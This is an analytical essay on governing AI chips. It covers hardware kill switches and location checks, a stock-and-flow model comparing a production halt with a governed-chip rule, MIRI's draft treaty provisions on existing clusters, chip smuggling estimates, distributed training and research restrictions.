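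In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). An attacker could gain more from an off-switch if more chips carried it. A hostile state that interrupted the supply of licences could stop every AI system that needed them, including those in hospitals and banks, and buyers abroad might fear that the United States would do the same.

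A long enough failure of communications with the licensing authority could also stop the chips, without an attacker needing a key. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-delivered storage devices as a backup. But in this design the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. A power cut during a communications failure would stop the chips at once, and they would need new licences to restart, even if they had received licences an hour before.

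Critics often compare governed chips to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read private messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, replies that location checks would not decrypt anything. Under the bill it supports, companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. This is a good answer for location checks but a weaker one for licences, which would let someone turn off other people's chips.

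Defenders of those stronger controls rely on openness. CNAS argues that well-designed mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor a back door. Engineers from rival countries could study a published design, then take apart a sample of finished chips to check that the circuits match. This would address the fear of hidden functions, though a publicly known switch can still attract attackers.

Defenders also point out that a control does not have to be unbreakable if inspectors can tell when someone has broken it. A chip's enclosure could change visibly or erase the chip's keys when someone opened it. If an owner tampered with 100 of 10,000 chips, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the altered chips. If the owner tampered with only 24, the chance would fall to about half. Inspection is therefore much better at preventing a large secret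 training run than at preventing the misuse of a model that fits on a few servers.

The method also depends on the owner's cooperation. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in June 2025 after inspections of its data centers raised concerns. Jensen Huang told senators that Megaspeed had not seemed to want Nvidia to look inside some of the boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A refusal can justify ending sales, but the seller still does not learn what was in the boxes.

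### What is ready now

The closest thing to a working product is Fleet Intelligence, a free software service that Nvidia introduced in 2025. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service lets customers track the location and condition of their GPUs and uses cryptography to check that nobody has altered them. The service relies partly on communication delays to check whether chips are in permitted places, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

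On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use the service, but it has given no start date. The companies' records would support audits by the US Commerce Department, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if these were all B300s, 100,000 of them would equal 250,000 H100e, or about 0.5% of the 50 million that may exist at the end of 2026.

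Fleet Intelligence does not turn these GPUs into governed chips. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* that the service has no kill switch. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a customer that doesn't use it, but that would do little to deter a smuggler who already has enough.

Public accounts conflict on whether stronger location checks are possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia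 did not comment. His claim is more believable because Nvidia decided later that month to require Fleet Intelligence abroad.

Independent researchers also expect location checks to be possible soon. IAPS considers a software-only version feasible and fairly cheap. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a set of methods that a government could introduce in about a year. CSET would start with a trial period in which companies could choose their own method. Later, it would have an independent organisation run the servers, because chip companies would have a conflict of interest.

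The controls that could stop or restrict a chip will take longer. A firmware licence could come first, since it would use existing security hardware, but it would be the easiest to defeat. The version with thousands of security blocks exists only as a design. Petrie notes that new hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and that chip companies would have to do much of the work. FlexHEG is also a proposal. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to start building such a system now, acknowledge that the hardware controls in particular are not all ready to deploy.

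The most specific estimate is that controls able to withstand covert attack by a state would take two to five years to develop. It comes from a 2024 CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, as interpreted by Scher and colleagues in November 2025. A state attacking covertly cannot dismantle thousands of chips or expel the inspectors, because it would be discovered. Controls that could survive an open attack would presumably take longer, if they are possible at all.

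If a serious development programme began at the end of 2026, the estimate implies that these chips would be ready between late 2028 and late 2031. The estimate predates models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which could help engineers find design flaws before production and help attackers find any that remain. Each quarter of waiting would add about 10 million ungoverned H100e at the rate expected for late 2026.

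In MIRI's proposal, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to chips at first, then let on-chip controls gradually replace some inspections as the controls became reliable. A governed-chip rule could be phased in the same way, requiring location checks and firmware licences from the start and stronger circuits in later generations of chips. In its first years, the rule would make smuggling harder but would depend on inspectors to detect dangerous work by lawful owners.

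## How would the two options compare over time?

A production halt and an immediate governed-chip rule would leave about the same number of ungoverned chips, because both would stop factories from making more of them. Under the rule, however, the total stock of chips would keep growing, and the safety of each new chip would depend on its controls. If governments let ungoverned production continue for two years while engineers improved the controls, the ungoverned stock could grow ninefold.

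### A stock-and-flow model

A small model shows where these results come from. It is an original illustration, not a published forecast, and it uses five quantities:

- U is the ungoverned stock, in millions of H100e.
- G is the governed stock, also in millions of H100e.
- g is the factor by which the total stock grows each year while factories are running.
- r is the share of chips that break or go out of use each year.
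- f is the share of governed chips whose controls fail, so that their owners can use them freely.

Each year, both stocks lose a share r. Running factories replace those chips and make enough extra ones for the total to grow by the factor g:

new chips = (g − 1 + r) × (U + G)

The new chips add to G if a governed-chip rule is in force and to U if not. During a halt there are no new chips. The number of chips that nobody effectively controls, called uncontrolled chips below, is:

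uncontrolled chips = U + f × G

The model starts at the end of 2026 with U = 60 and G = 0. In May, Epoch AI expected the stock to triple in 2026, as it did in 2025, which would bring it to 60 million H100e. The baseline used so far was 50 million. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 very large sites had about 12 million H100e in July, or 27% of the AI compute in use worldwide. That implies a world total of about 44 million by mid-year, which favours the higher estimate, although some of those sites were still under construction.

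The other starting values are g = 3, r = 5% and f = 5%. The value of f is a guess, because nobody has measured how often such controls would fail.

In the first year, 5% of the 60 million existing H100e go out of use, leaving 57 million. Factories make (3 − 1 + 0.05) × 60 = 123 million new ones, which brings the total to 180 million.

### Four cases

The table follows four policies from the start of 2027. Each cell gives the ungoverned stock and then the governed stock, in millions of H100e.

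| Policy | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 57 / 0 | 54 / 0 | 51 / 0 |
| Governed chips only | 57 / 123 | 54 / 486 | 51 / 1,569 |
| No rule for two years, then governed chips only | 180 / 0 | 540 / 0 | 513 / 1,107 |
| Halt for two years, then governed chips only | 57 / 0 | 54 / 0 | 51 / 111 |

Waiting two years to impose a rule would leave ten times as many ungoverned chips as either a halt or an immediate governed-chip rule. The industry would add an average of 10 million ungoverned H100-equivalents a month in 2027, half of what it had sold in total by the end of 2025. A rule that began in 2029 would have little effect on those chips for years, because they would be nearly new.

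Tripling can't continue for long. At the B200's 475 watts per H100e, a stock of 540 million would need more than 250 gigawatts for the chips alone, about 50 times the average consumption of New York City. Newer chips will use less power for the same work, but the 2029 figures are still a guide to the direction of change rather than a realistic forecast.

The table also weakens the case for waiting until the controls are good. If governments imposed the rule at once with weak controls, and owners eventually defeated them on every chip, there would be 540 million uncontrolled H100e at the end of 2028, the same number as if governments had waited. If the controls held on half of the new chips, there would be 297 million.

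This count leaves out other kinds of harm, such as attacks through an off-switch. Officials who trusted a weak control might also send fewer inspectors. Starting with location checks would reduce the first risk but not the second.

### When controls fail

In the model, an immediate rule results in 486 million governed H100e at the end of 2028. If owners could unlock 5% of them, they would free 24 million, more than all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Adding the 54 million ungoverned H100e would bring the uncontrolled total to 78 million, compared with 60 million when the rule began and 54 million at the end of 2028 under a halt.

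For the number to fall, the chips that wear out must outnumber the governed chips that owners unlock. In the first year, this requires:

f < r / (g − 1 + r) = 0.05 / 2.05 ≈ 2.4%

The number would stay below 60 million until the end of 2028 only if no more than about 1.2% of the controls failed. This limit becomes stricter each year because the governed stock grows while the ungoverned stock shrinks.

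An average failure rate of 5% could describe very different situations. If faults occurred at random, a cloud company with a million governed chips would have 50,000 faulty ones and might never notice. It would be far more dangerous if one government learned to unlock every chip on its territory and 5% of the world's governed chips were there, because that government alone would control 24 million H100e of unlocked chips.

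A design flaw shared by every chip would be worse still. A 5% chance of such a flaw would also free 24 million H100e on average, but the actual number would be either zero or all 486 million. This is a strong reason to use several different designs, as Petrie recommends within a single chip, and to avoid relying on one company's security hardware for the world's supply.

### Changing the assumptions

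The next table changes the assumptions and gives the number of uncontrolled chips at the end of 2028, in millions of H100e.

| Assumption | Halt | Governed chips only | No rule for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 54 | 78 | 540 |
| Stock grows 2.25-fold a year | 54 | 67 | 304 |
| Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | 54 | 84 | 653 |
| Spending on chips stays flat | 54 | 60 | 171 |
| Start at 50 million, with 2.5-fold growth | 45 | 58 | 313 |
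| No chips go out of use | 60 | 84 | 540 |
| 20% of chips go out of use each year | 38 | 63 | 540 |
| 1% of controls fail | 54 | 59 | 540 |
| 20% of controls fail | 54 | 151 | 540 |

The growth rates come from past estimates: AI 2027 forecast 2.25-fold growth a year, and Epoch AI calculated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. For flat spending, the model uses Epoch AI's figure that AI chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, so sales would rise from 40 million H100e in 2026 to 52 million in 2027 and 68 million in 2028.

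Growth in spending matters most for a government deciding whether to wait. A two-year delay would leave 171 million ungoverned H100e if spending stayed flat, nearly triple the starting stock, and 653 million if spending kept growing. Controls that can withstand covert attack by a state might not be ready until late 2031, and a five-year wait would leave about 480 million ungoverned H100e even with flat spending, eight times as many as at the start.

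Once a governed-chip rule is in force, the failure rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. A government can track growth through quarterly sales, but it might learn the true failure rate only after someone has used the unlocked chips.

Chip lifetime matters less over two years than it would over a longer period. A shorter lifetime makes every policy that stops ungoverned production more effective, but it doesn't help a government that waits, because factories replace the lost chips with new ungoverned ones.

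The model also assumes that chips go out of use at the same rate under every policy, but owners would probably give up old chips sooner under a governed-chip rule than under a halt. If 20% of chips went out of use each year under the rule and 5% under the halt, and only 1% of controls failed, the rule would leave 43 million uncontrolled H100e at the end of 2028, compared with 54 million under the halt. This advantage would disappear if owners sold their old chips instead of destroying them.

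### Share of the stock or absolute number?

Ungoverned chips would make up about a third of the world's compute after one year of the rule, and about a tenth after two. Their share of the capacity to run AI agents would fall faster, because newer chips are much better at this work. If that capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Li found, ungoverned chips would provide about a fifth of it after one year.

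Scher and colleagues argue in their treaty proposal that the danger comes from the "absolute number of unmonitored chips" as well as from their share. They are replying to people who think governments can ignore old chips because new ones will soon outnumber them. The percentages above make a governed-chip rule look very effective, but in the model the number of unmonitored chips falls by only 5% in a year, while their share falls by two-thirds.

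Each side's share of compute does matter when attackers and defenders compete. Both use AI to look for flaws in software, and the side with more compute can search more code. At the end of 2028, lawful owners of governed chips could have up to nine times as much compute as everyone using ungoverned ones, and they could fix many flaws before attackers found them. This advantage exists only if defenders buy that compute and people install the fixes.

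A developer's share of the world's compute also matters in a commercial race. A developer that avoided governed chips would compete for customers and staff against companies with access to nine-tenths of that compute. It would probably fall behind, so other developers would feel less pressure to cut corners to keep up with it. However, the lawful developers' larger share would not be reassuring if they were themselves building dangerous systems.

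A secret project needs only enough chips for its task, and the 486 million governed H100e elsewhere do not reduce the number available to it. A training run at the likely scale of late 2026 needs about 650,000 H100e for 90 days, so the 54 million ungoverned H100e left at the end of 2028 could support 83 such runs at once.

Better methods would make the same chips more useful over time. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 54 million H100e at the end of 2028 could do as much as 487 million could with the methods of late 2026. The ungoverned stock would become less capable each year only if more than two-thirds of it disappeared annually. They warn that if this progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous, and that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those.

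The chip count leaves out one advantage of the halt, which is slower progress in methods. Under a governed-chip rule, lawful developers could keep running larger experiments, and the methods they discovered would also help people with ungoverned chips. If a halt immediately slowed progress in methods to 1.5-fold a year, the same 54 million H100e would be equivalent to 122 million in late-2026 terms, a quarter of the figure for threefold progress, though the slowdown would probably come later.

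A government can't learn much about the misuse of open-weight models from either the share or the total number of chips, because someone who needs 24 chips can find them in a stock of 54 million or 540 million.

### Halting first and shifting later

A halt followed by a governed-chip rule would avoid the ninefold growth and still let production resume. In the model, a two-year halt results in 162 million H100e at the end of 2029, a tenth of the total under an immediate rule. With a 5% failure rate, 57 million would be uncontrolled, compared with 130 million if governed production had started in 2027. The chips made after the halt would probably also have better controls, since engineers would have two more years to work on them.

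At the end of 2028, the world would have 54 million H100e for medicine, business, research and other uses under a halt, compared with 540 million under an immediate rule. Whether a halt would be worth that loss depends largely on how good the first generation of controls would be. A halt would prevent only 5 million uncontrolled H100e if governments expected 1% of the controls to fail, but 97 million if they expected 20% to fail.

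The model probably overstates how fast production would recover. In it, factories make 111 million H100e in the first year after the halt, nearly three times their output in 2026. Factories that had been idle for two years, and had lost staff and suppliers, might struggle to make even the 40 million of 2026. In that case there would be about 91 million H100e at the end of 2029, and governments would have more time to find faults in the new controls before the chips became numerous.

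A complete halt would also hinder the development of governance-enabled chips, which it was meant to allow time for. Engineers can test much of a design in simulation, but they need finished chips to find out whether someone with a laboratory can defeat the controls. A halt intended to end in a rule allowing only governed chips would have to exempt small batches for testing, and inspectors would have to account for every chip in them.

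Halting production first would give chip companies a powerful reason to finish the governance controls, because they would have no new AI chips to sell until the controls passed inspection. While ungoverned production is legal, a company that spends heavily on controls gets slower or more expensive chips than its competitors. But a halt would also give companies a reason to press for approval of controls that weren't ready, so someone other than the chip makers would need to judge when production could resume.

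### How MIRI's draft treaty combines the options

Article VI of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let factories keep making AI chips only if the chips could be tracked. An international agency called the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring of chip factories and follow each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale until it was installed in a declared facility. Any factory that the agency could not track would have to stop making AI chips until the agency declared that acceptable tracking was in place.

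The draft would rely on inspectors at first, so tracked chips would not necessarily be governed chips. A government could therefore begin before on-chip controls were ready, and would not have to choose between a long halt and two more years of ungoverned production. In the model, tracked chips belong in G, and f becomes the share of those chips that owners hide or misuse despite the inspectors.

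The draft also lets the treaty's governing council, led by the United States and China, cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. The cap would allow enough production to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses. It is meant to lengthen breakout time, the time a country would need to build a prohibited AI system after leaving the treaty.

A low average value of f would hide failure by withdrawal, because a departing country takes all its chips with it. Without a cap, a country holding a tenth of the world's chips would have 54 million H100e at the end of 2028. If a cap instead allowed the total stock to grow by 10% a year, factories would make 9 million H100e in 2027, under a quarter of their 2026 output, and the world total would be 73 million at the end of 2028. The departing country would have about 7 million. That would still be more than OpenAI, Google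 DeepMind and Anthropic together used at the end of 2025, so a cap that began in 2027 could limit a breakout but not prevent one.

Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, who helped write the draft, had proposed the Chip Production Moratorium only four months earlier. The draft does not ban production outright, mainly because new chips could bring large benefits in uses that the treaty permits, such as running existing models. A ban would reduce the risk that someone diverts new chips, but inspectors would still have to check that factories had closed or were making only other kinds of chip.

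Scher and colleagues also see permission to make chips as a reason for countries to join the treaty. Members could manufacture and own AI chips without provoking a hostile response from other members. Countries outside the treaty would normally be refused both chips and the equipment to make them. A worldwide ban on chip production would remove this incentive to join.

The authors keep a ban on chip production in reserve in case monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. They acknowledge that their more permissive plan would leave less time to respond to a violation. If governments shut down both the existing chips and the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. With chips and factories in place, it could move quickly. The authors are optimistic that strong verification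 and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough to stop it.

The draft treaty is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips. Members could usually sell chips to one another, but the whole governing council would have to agree to a sale of equipment. A chip lasts a few years, while a factory can supply new ones for much longer. A cap on output is not enough by itself, because a factory running below capacity can raise production as soon as its government leaves the treaty.

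## Can the chips already in use be brought under control?

Governments could probably bring most existing AI compute under control within weeks or months, because most of it sits in a small number of very large data centers. The rest would be much harder to find and could be enough for a large training run. If 1% of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden, those 500,000 would be more than seven times what a 90-day run on the scale of Grok 4 needs.

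A production halt or a governed-chip rule would need a separate programme for existing chips. Governments would have to find and register the chips, guard or move them, check what they run, and switch off or destroy any they could not check. MIRI's draft treaty deals with new chips in Article VI and with existing ones mainly in Article V.

### What Article V would require

Scher and colleagues would require each country to find every "covered chip cluster" on its territory, meaning any set of AI chips with more computing power or more memory (1,280 gigabytes) than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or work together on one job. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, about the hardware needed to run Kimi K3, would qualify. Smaller open-weight models would still fit on clusters below the limit.

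Countries would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to bring these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and describe how they are connected. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Otherwise an owner could hide chips and claim to have destroyed them, or secretly repair broken ones later.

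Owners could keep their chips. A data center with more than 10,000 H100e could usually stay where it was, with added cameras and security. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

The limit follows from the treaty's training thresholds. At half of peak speed, 16 H100s perform:

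16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed they reach the draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and its ban at 10^24 FLOP in two years.

The table gives the same calculation for other cluster sizes. It also lists the registration deadlines from an appendix to the draft, and the draft's assessment of how hard clusters of each size would be to find.

| Cluster (H100e) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Deadline | Difficulty of finding it |
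|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 | Difficult |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Very difficult |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | None | Not attempted |

Except for the largest clusters, the deadlines in the appendix roughly match the time a cluster would need to finish a prohibited run. However, the appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100e, while Article V allows 120 days for everything above 16. The longer deadline seems more realistic. Scher and colleagues describe all their thresholds as guesses that need more study, and say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100e.

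### How the authorities would search

The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts. A site that size needs substations and transmission lines, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, because they use similar amounts of electricity and could conceal a data center. Outsiders can already learn a lot about large sites. For example, in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

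Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary server room, so satellites and electricity meters are of little use in finding them. The authorities would have to rely on sales records, informants, interviews with technicians, and undercover operations against illegal dealers. They could also pay people to hand over their chips. Under a governed-chip rule, they could require people to surrender old chips before buying new ones.

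These methods work best for a government searching its own territory. Foreign inspectors cannot run undercover operations and might see only samples of a country's sales records. They would depend more on satellites, whistleblowers and spies. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation.

Searching for the largest clusters first would cover most of the chips quickly, but it would give the owners of smaller clusters time to hide theirs. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e before any treaty takes effect.

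### Checking, retrofitting and switching off

Once the chips were in declared facilities, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used them for prohibited training. The draft treaty lets them install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and limit the connections between chips. They could also ask the operator for a record of its work and rerun parts of that work to see whether the results match.

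AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is optimistic about this kind of inspection, comparing training a model without the inspectors' knowledge to getting a plane off a runway without air traffic control noticing. The comparison is persuasive for a known data center with inspectors inside, but it doesn't apply to one that nobody has found.

Continuous inspection is expensive and intrusive, so Scher and colleagues hope to replace some of it with controls added to existing chips. They expect suitable controls to take two to five years to develop, and think the retrofit could then take another one to two years if the authorities were already tracking the chips. If development began at the end of 2026, retrofits would be complete between late 2029 and late 2033. Chips sold by the end of 2026 would wear out by the end of 2032 if they lasted six years, so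 a slow retrofit might arrive too late for most of them.

A software update could come much sooner. Many AI chips have a secure area that could report the chip's location after a firmware change. Owners could refuse the update, so the draft suggests combining it with security fixes they want. According to the draft, this would probably work mainly against individuals and other private owners, not against a determined government.

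If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the draft would require the operator to power them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Barnett calls this a last resort because it would also end the chips' legitimate uses. Destroying the chips would lengthen breakout time, but Scher and colleagues do not think the extra time is clearly worth losing the chips if monitoring works.

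### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are a problem for any search that starts from sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000 H100e, is about a third of China's AI compute. A single developer with that much compute could carry out a 90-day training run as large as the largest runs are likely to be in late 2026.

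Other estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods and units. CNAS (2025) estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025, which also counts chips. That estimate is compatible with Epoch AI's median because the newest chips are each worth more than two H100e.

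All these figures depend on how much smuggling has gone undetected. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100e. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of the trade remains hidden. The documented cases imply a total of about 600,000 H100e if 50% is hidden and about 3 million if 90% is.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per H100, the price Scher and colleagues use, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 100,000 chips.

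If the Chinese government wanted to find the chips that are illegal under American law, it could probably locate many of them by questioning data center operators. But the United States would have no reliable sales records to check China's declaration against, so it might suspect that an honest declaration was incomplete and might be unable to disprove a dishonest one.

### Military sites and small owners

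Governments are unlikely to give foreign inspectors free access to military and intelligence data centers. The draft treaty allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as automated monitoring with less physical access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might consider this unfair. Barnett adds that even a government with nothing to hide has to be able to prove that it has nothing to hide.

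Inspectors who suspect violations at a site could request an extra visit, called a challenge inspection. Under Article III, the treaty's Executive Council approves these inspections, and it acts only when its members agree. The first members would be the United States and China, so either might be able to block an inspection of its own sites. Each country's intelligence agencies would still be free to investigate the other country.

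The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 equivalents alone, as long as their owners do not combine them or move them to avoid monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, but start-ups and university laboratories often do. The draft asks governments only for "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone buys enough loose chips to build a larger cluster.

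### Training a model across many small sites

A group could try to avoid inspectors by spreading a training run over many clusters, each too small to attract attention. This is impractical with ordinary training methods because the chips exchange their corrections to the model after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

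Researchers have reduced the traffic enormously by letting each site train alone for many steps before it shares its updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run so far by total compute. The run trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, on chips from participants who earned rewards for contributing and could join or leave at any time. Each site did 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to its copy of the model and saved the rest to add to later updates.

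Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position. A site therefore sent 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. For the whole model, this cut each upload from 288 gigabytes to about 2.

The run used 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about half the draft treaty's limit for prohibited training and a thousandth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Each site had at least eight Nvidia B200s, which together slightly exceed the treaty's limit of 16 H100e, so Article V would have covered every site. A similar project could stay under that limit by using six B200s per site.

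Spreading training across many sites also makes it less efficient. In experiments cited by Epoch AI, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If the penalty keeps growing at that rate, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one in a single data center. The table applies this penalty to 90-day runs on sites with 16 H100e each, running at half of peak speed.

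| Equivalent run in one data center | Sites needed without a penalty | Sites needed with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 8 | 14 |
| 10^25 FLOP, like DeepSeek V4-Pro | 80 | 240 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, like Grok 4 | 4,000 | 30,000 |

A government could plausibly hide 240 small server rooms, and a well-organised company might hide them for a few months, but it is hard to imagine anyone hiding 30,000. Small sites therefore threaten the treaty's low training limits much more than they threaten a limit near today's frontier.

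Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. It still doubts that internet runs will catch up this decade, because their organisers will struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, the volunteer protein-simulation project Folding@home had enough computing power to perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is far below the frontier but 20 times the treaty's limit.

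Post-training is easier to spread across separate computers than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, most of the work can be generating answers, which requires little communication between computers. Prime Intellect, a distributed-training company, used more than 800 computers to post-train its INTELLECT-2 model.

Large companies are improving these methods for their own reasons. Google DeepMind (2026) has trained models over connections no faster than ordinary internet links, and has combined different generations of TPUs in one training run. The method lets Google use spare chips wherever they are. It could also make old chips more useful to someone trying to avoid inspectors.

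### Proposed answers to distributed training

One proposal would limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. In runs like Covenant-72B, every site holds a complete copy of the model. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site with the draft treaty's maximum of 1,280 gigabytes could train a model with up to 80 billion weights. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and would need 20 times as much memory.

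The limit would restrict model size but not total training compute. A developer could reach 10^25 FLOP by training an 80-billion-weight model on 21 trillion tokens, fewer than the 33 trillion used for V4-Pro. A site can also keep part of the data in ordinary computer memory when the chips do not need it, as the Covenant-72B sites did.

Another way around a memory limit is to split the model so that each site holds only a few of its layers. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a test with a 100-billion-weight model on 48 separate A100 chips in five American data centers. The chips worked about 65% as fast as chips in one place. The run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so it used about 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B and did not produce a finished model. Splitting a model also requires much more frequent communication, and these chips had faster connections than most homes have.

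Barnett suggests several other responses. Governments could lower the limit on unmonitored clusters, though this would mean inspecting many more people. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, but skilled operators might disguise it, and a site that uploads 2 gigabytes at a time does not stand out much. Intelligence agencies could try to infiltrate the projects.

Anyone running a secret project could also rent the chips. A developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies so that no company saw enough of it to notify the authorities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report. Cloud companies could counter it by comparing customer records with one another.

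The same paper discusses a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing". Mueller argues that governments could control AI only by controlling computing in general, which is unrealistic at best. The paper warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if distributed methods keep improving. The evidence so far supports a narrower worry than Mueller's, since nobody has come close to training a frontier model over the internet.

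### Why the draft also restricts research

Better training methods would weaken every limit in Article V. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, then in a little under six years a training run of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4. At that point, 16 H100s could complete in two years training that required one of the world's largest clusters in 2025. The authorities would have to keep lowering the limits.

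Article VIII of the draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on distributed training and better AI chips, because advances in either would make secret projects easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

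The restrictions would be useful even if they only slowed research. If methods improved 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, it would be about 15 years before a training run of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4. But one important discovery could shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

Enforcement would mean monitoring people as well as machines. The draft proposes interviewing researchers, recording where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. Governments could keep track of a group that size, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics of AI.

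There are some precedents for controlling dangerous knowledge. Under a 1946 law, the United States treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even someone outside the government. From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills. But nuclear scientists needed rare materials to turn an idea into a weapon, whereas an AI researcher can test an idea on a few chips, and the draft would let anyone do training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval.

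The limits on large training runs would help somewhat, because researchers could not legally test whether a new method worked at scale. But they could still move to a country outside the treaty or join a classified programme. Barnett points out that restrictions on people would also lose much of their effect if AI systems could do the research themselves. Early versions of such systems already help with research at the leading companies.

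The restrictions would also be hard to define. A technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may work just as well for a general-purpose one. The draft makes an international office responsible for deciding what to restrict, and that office would have to judge research before anyone fully understood its uses.

### How arms control has dealt with existing stocks

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both existing warships and new ones. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed on how many capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each could have. The treaty listed the ships each navy could keep, and the three largest navies had to scrap dozens of others. They had six months to make most of those ships unfit for combat and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed not to start building new capital ships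 for about ten years.

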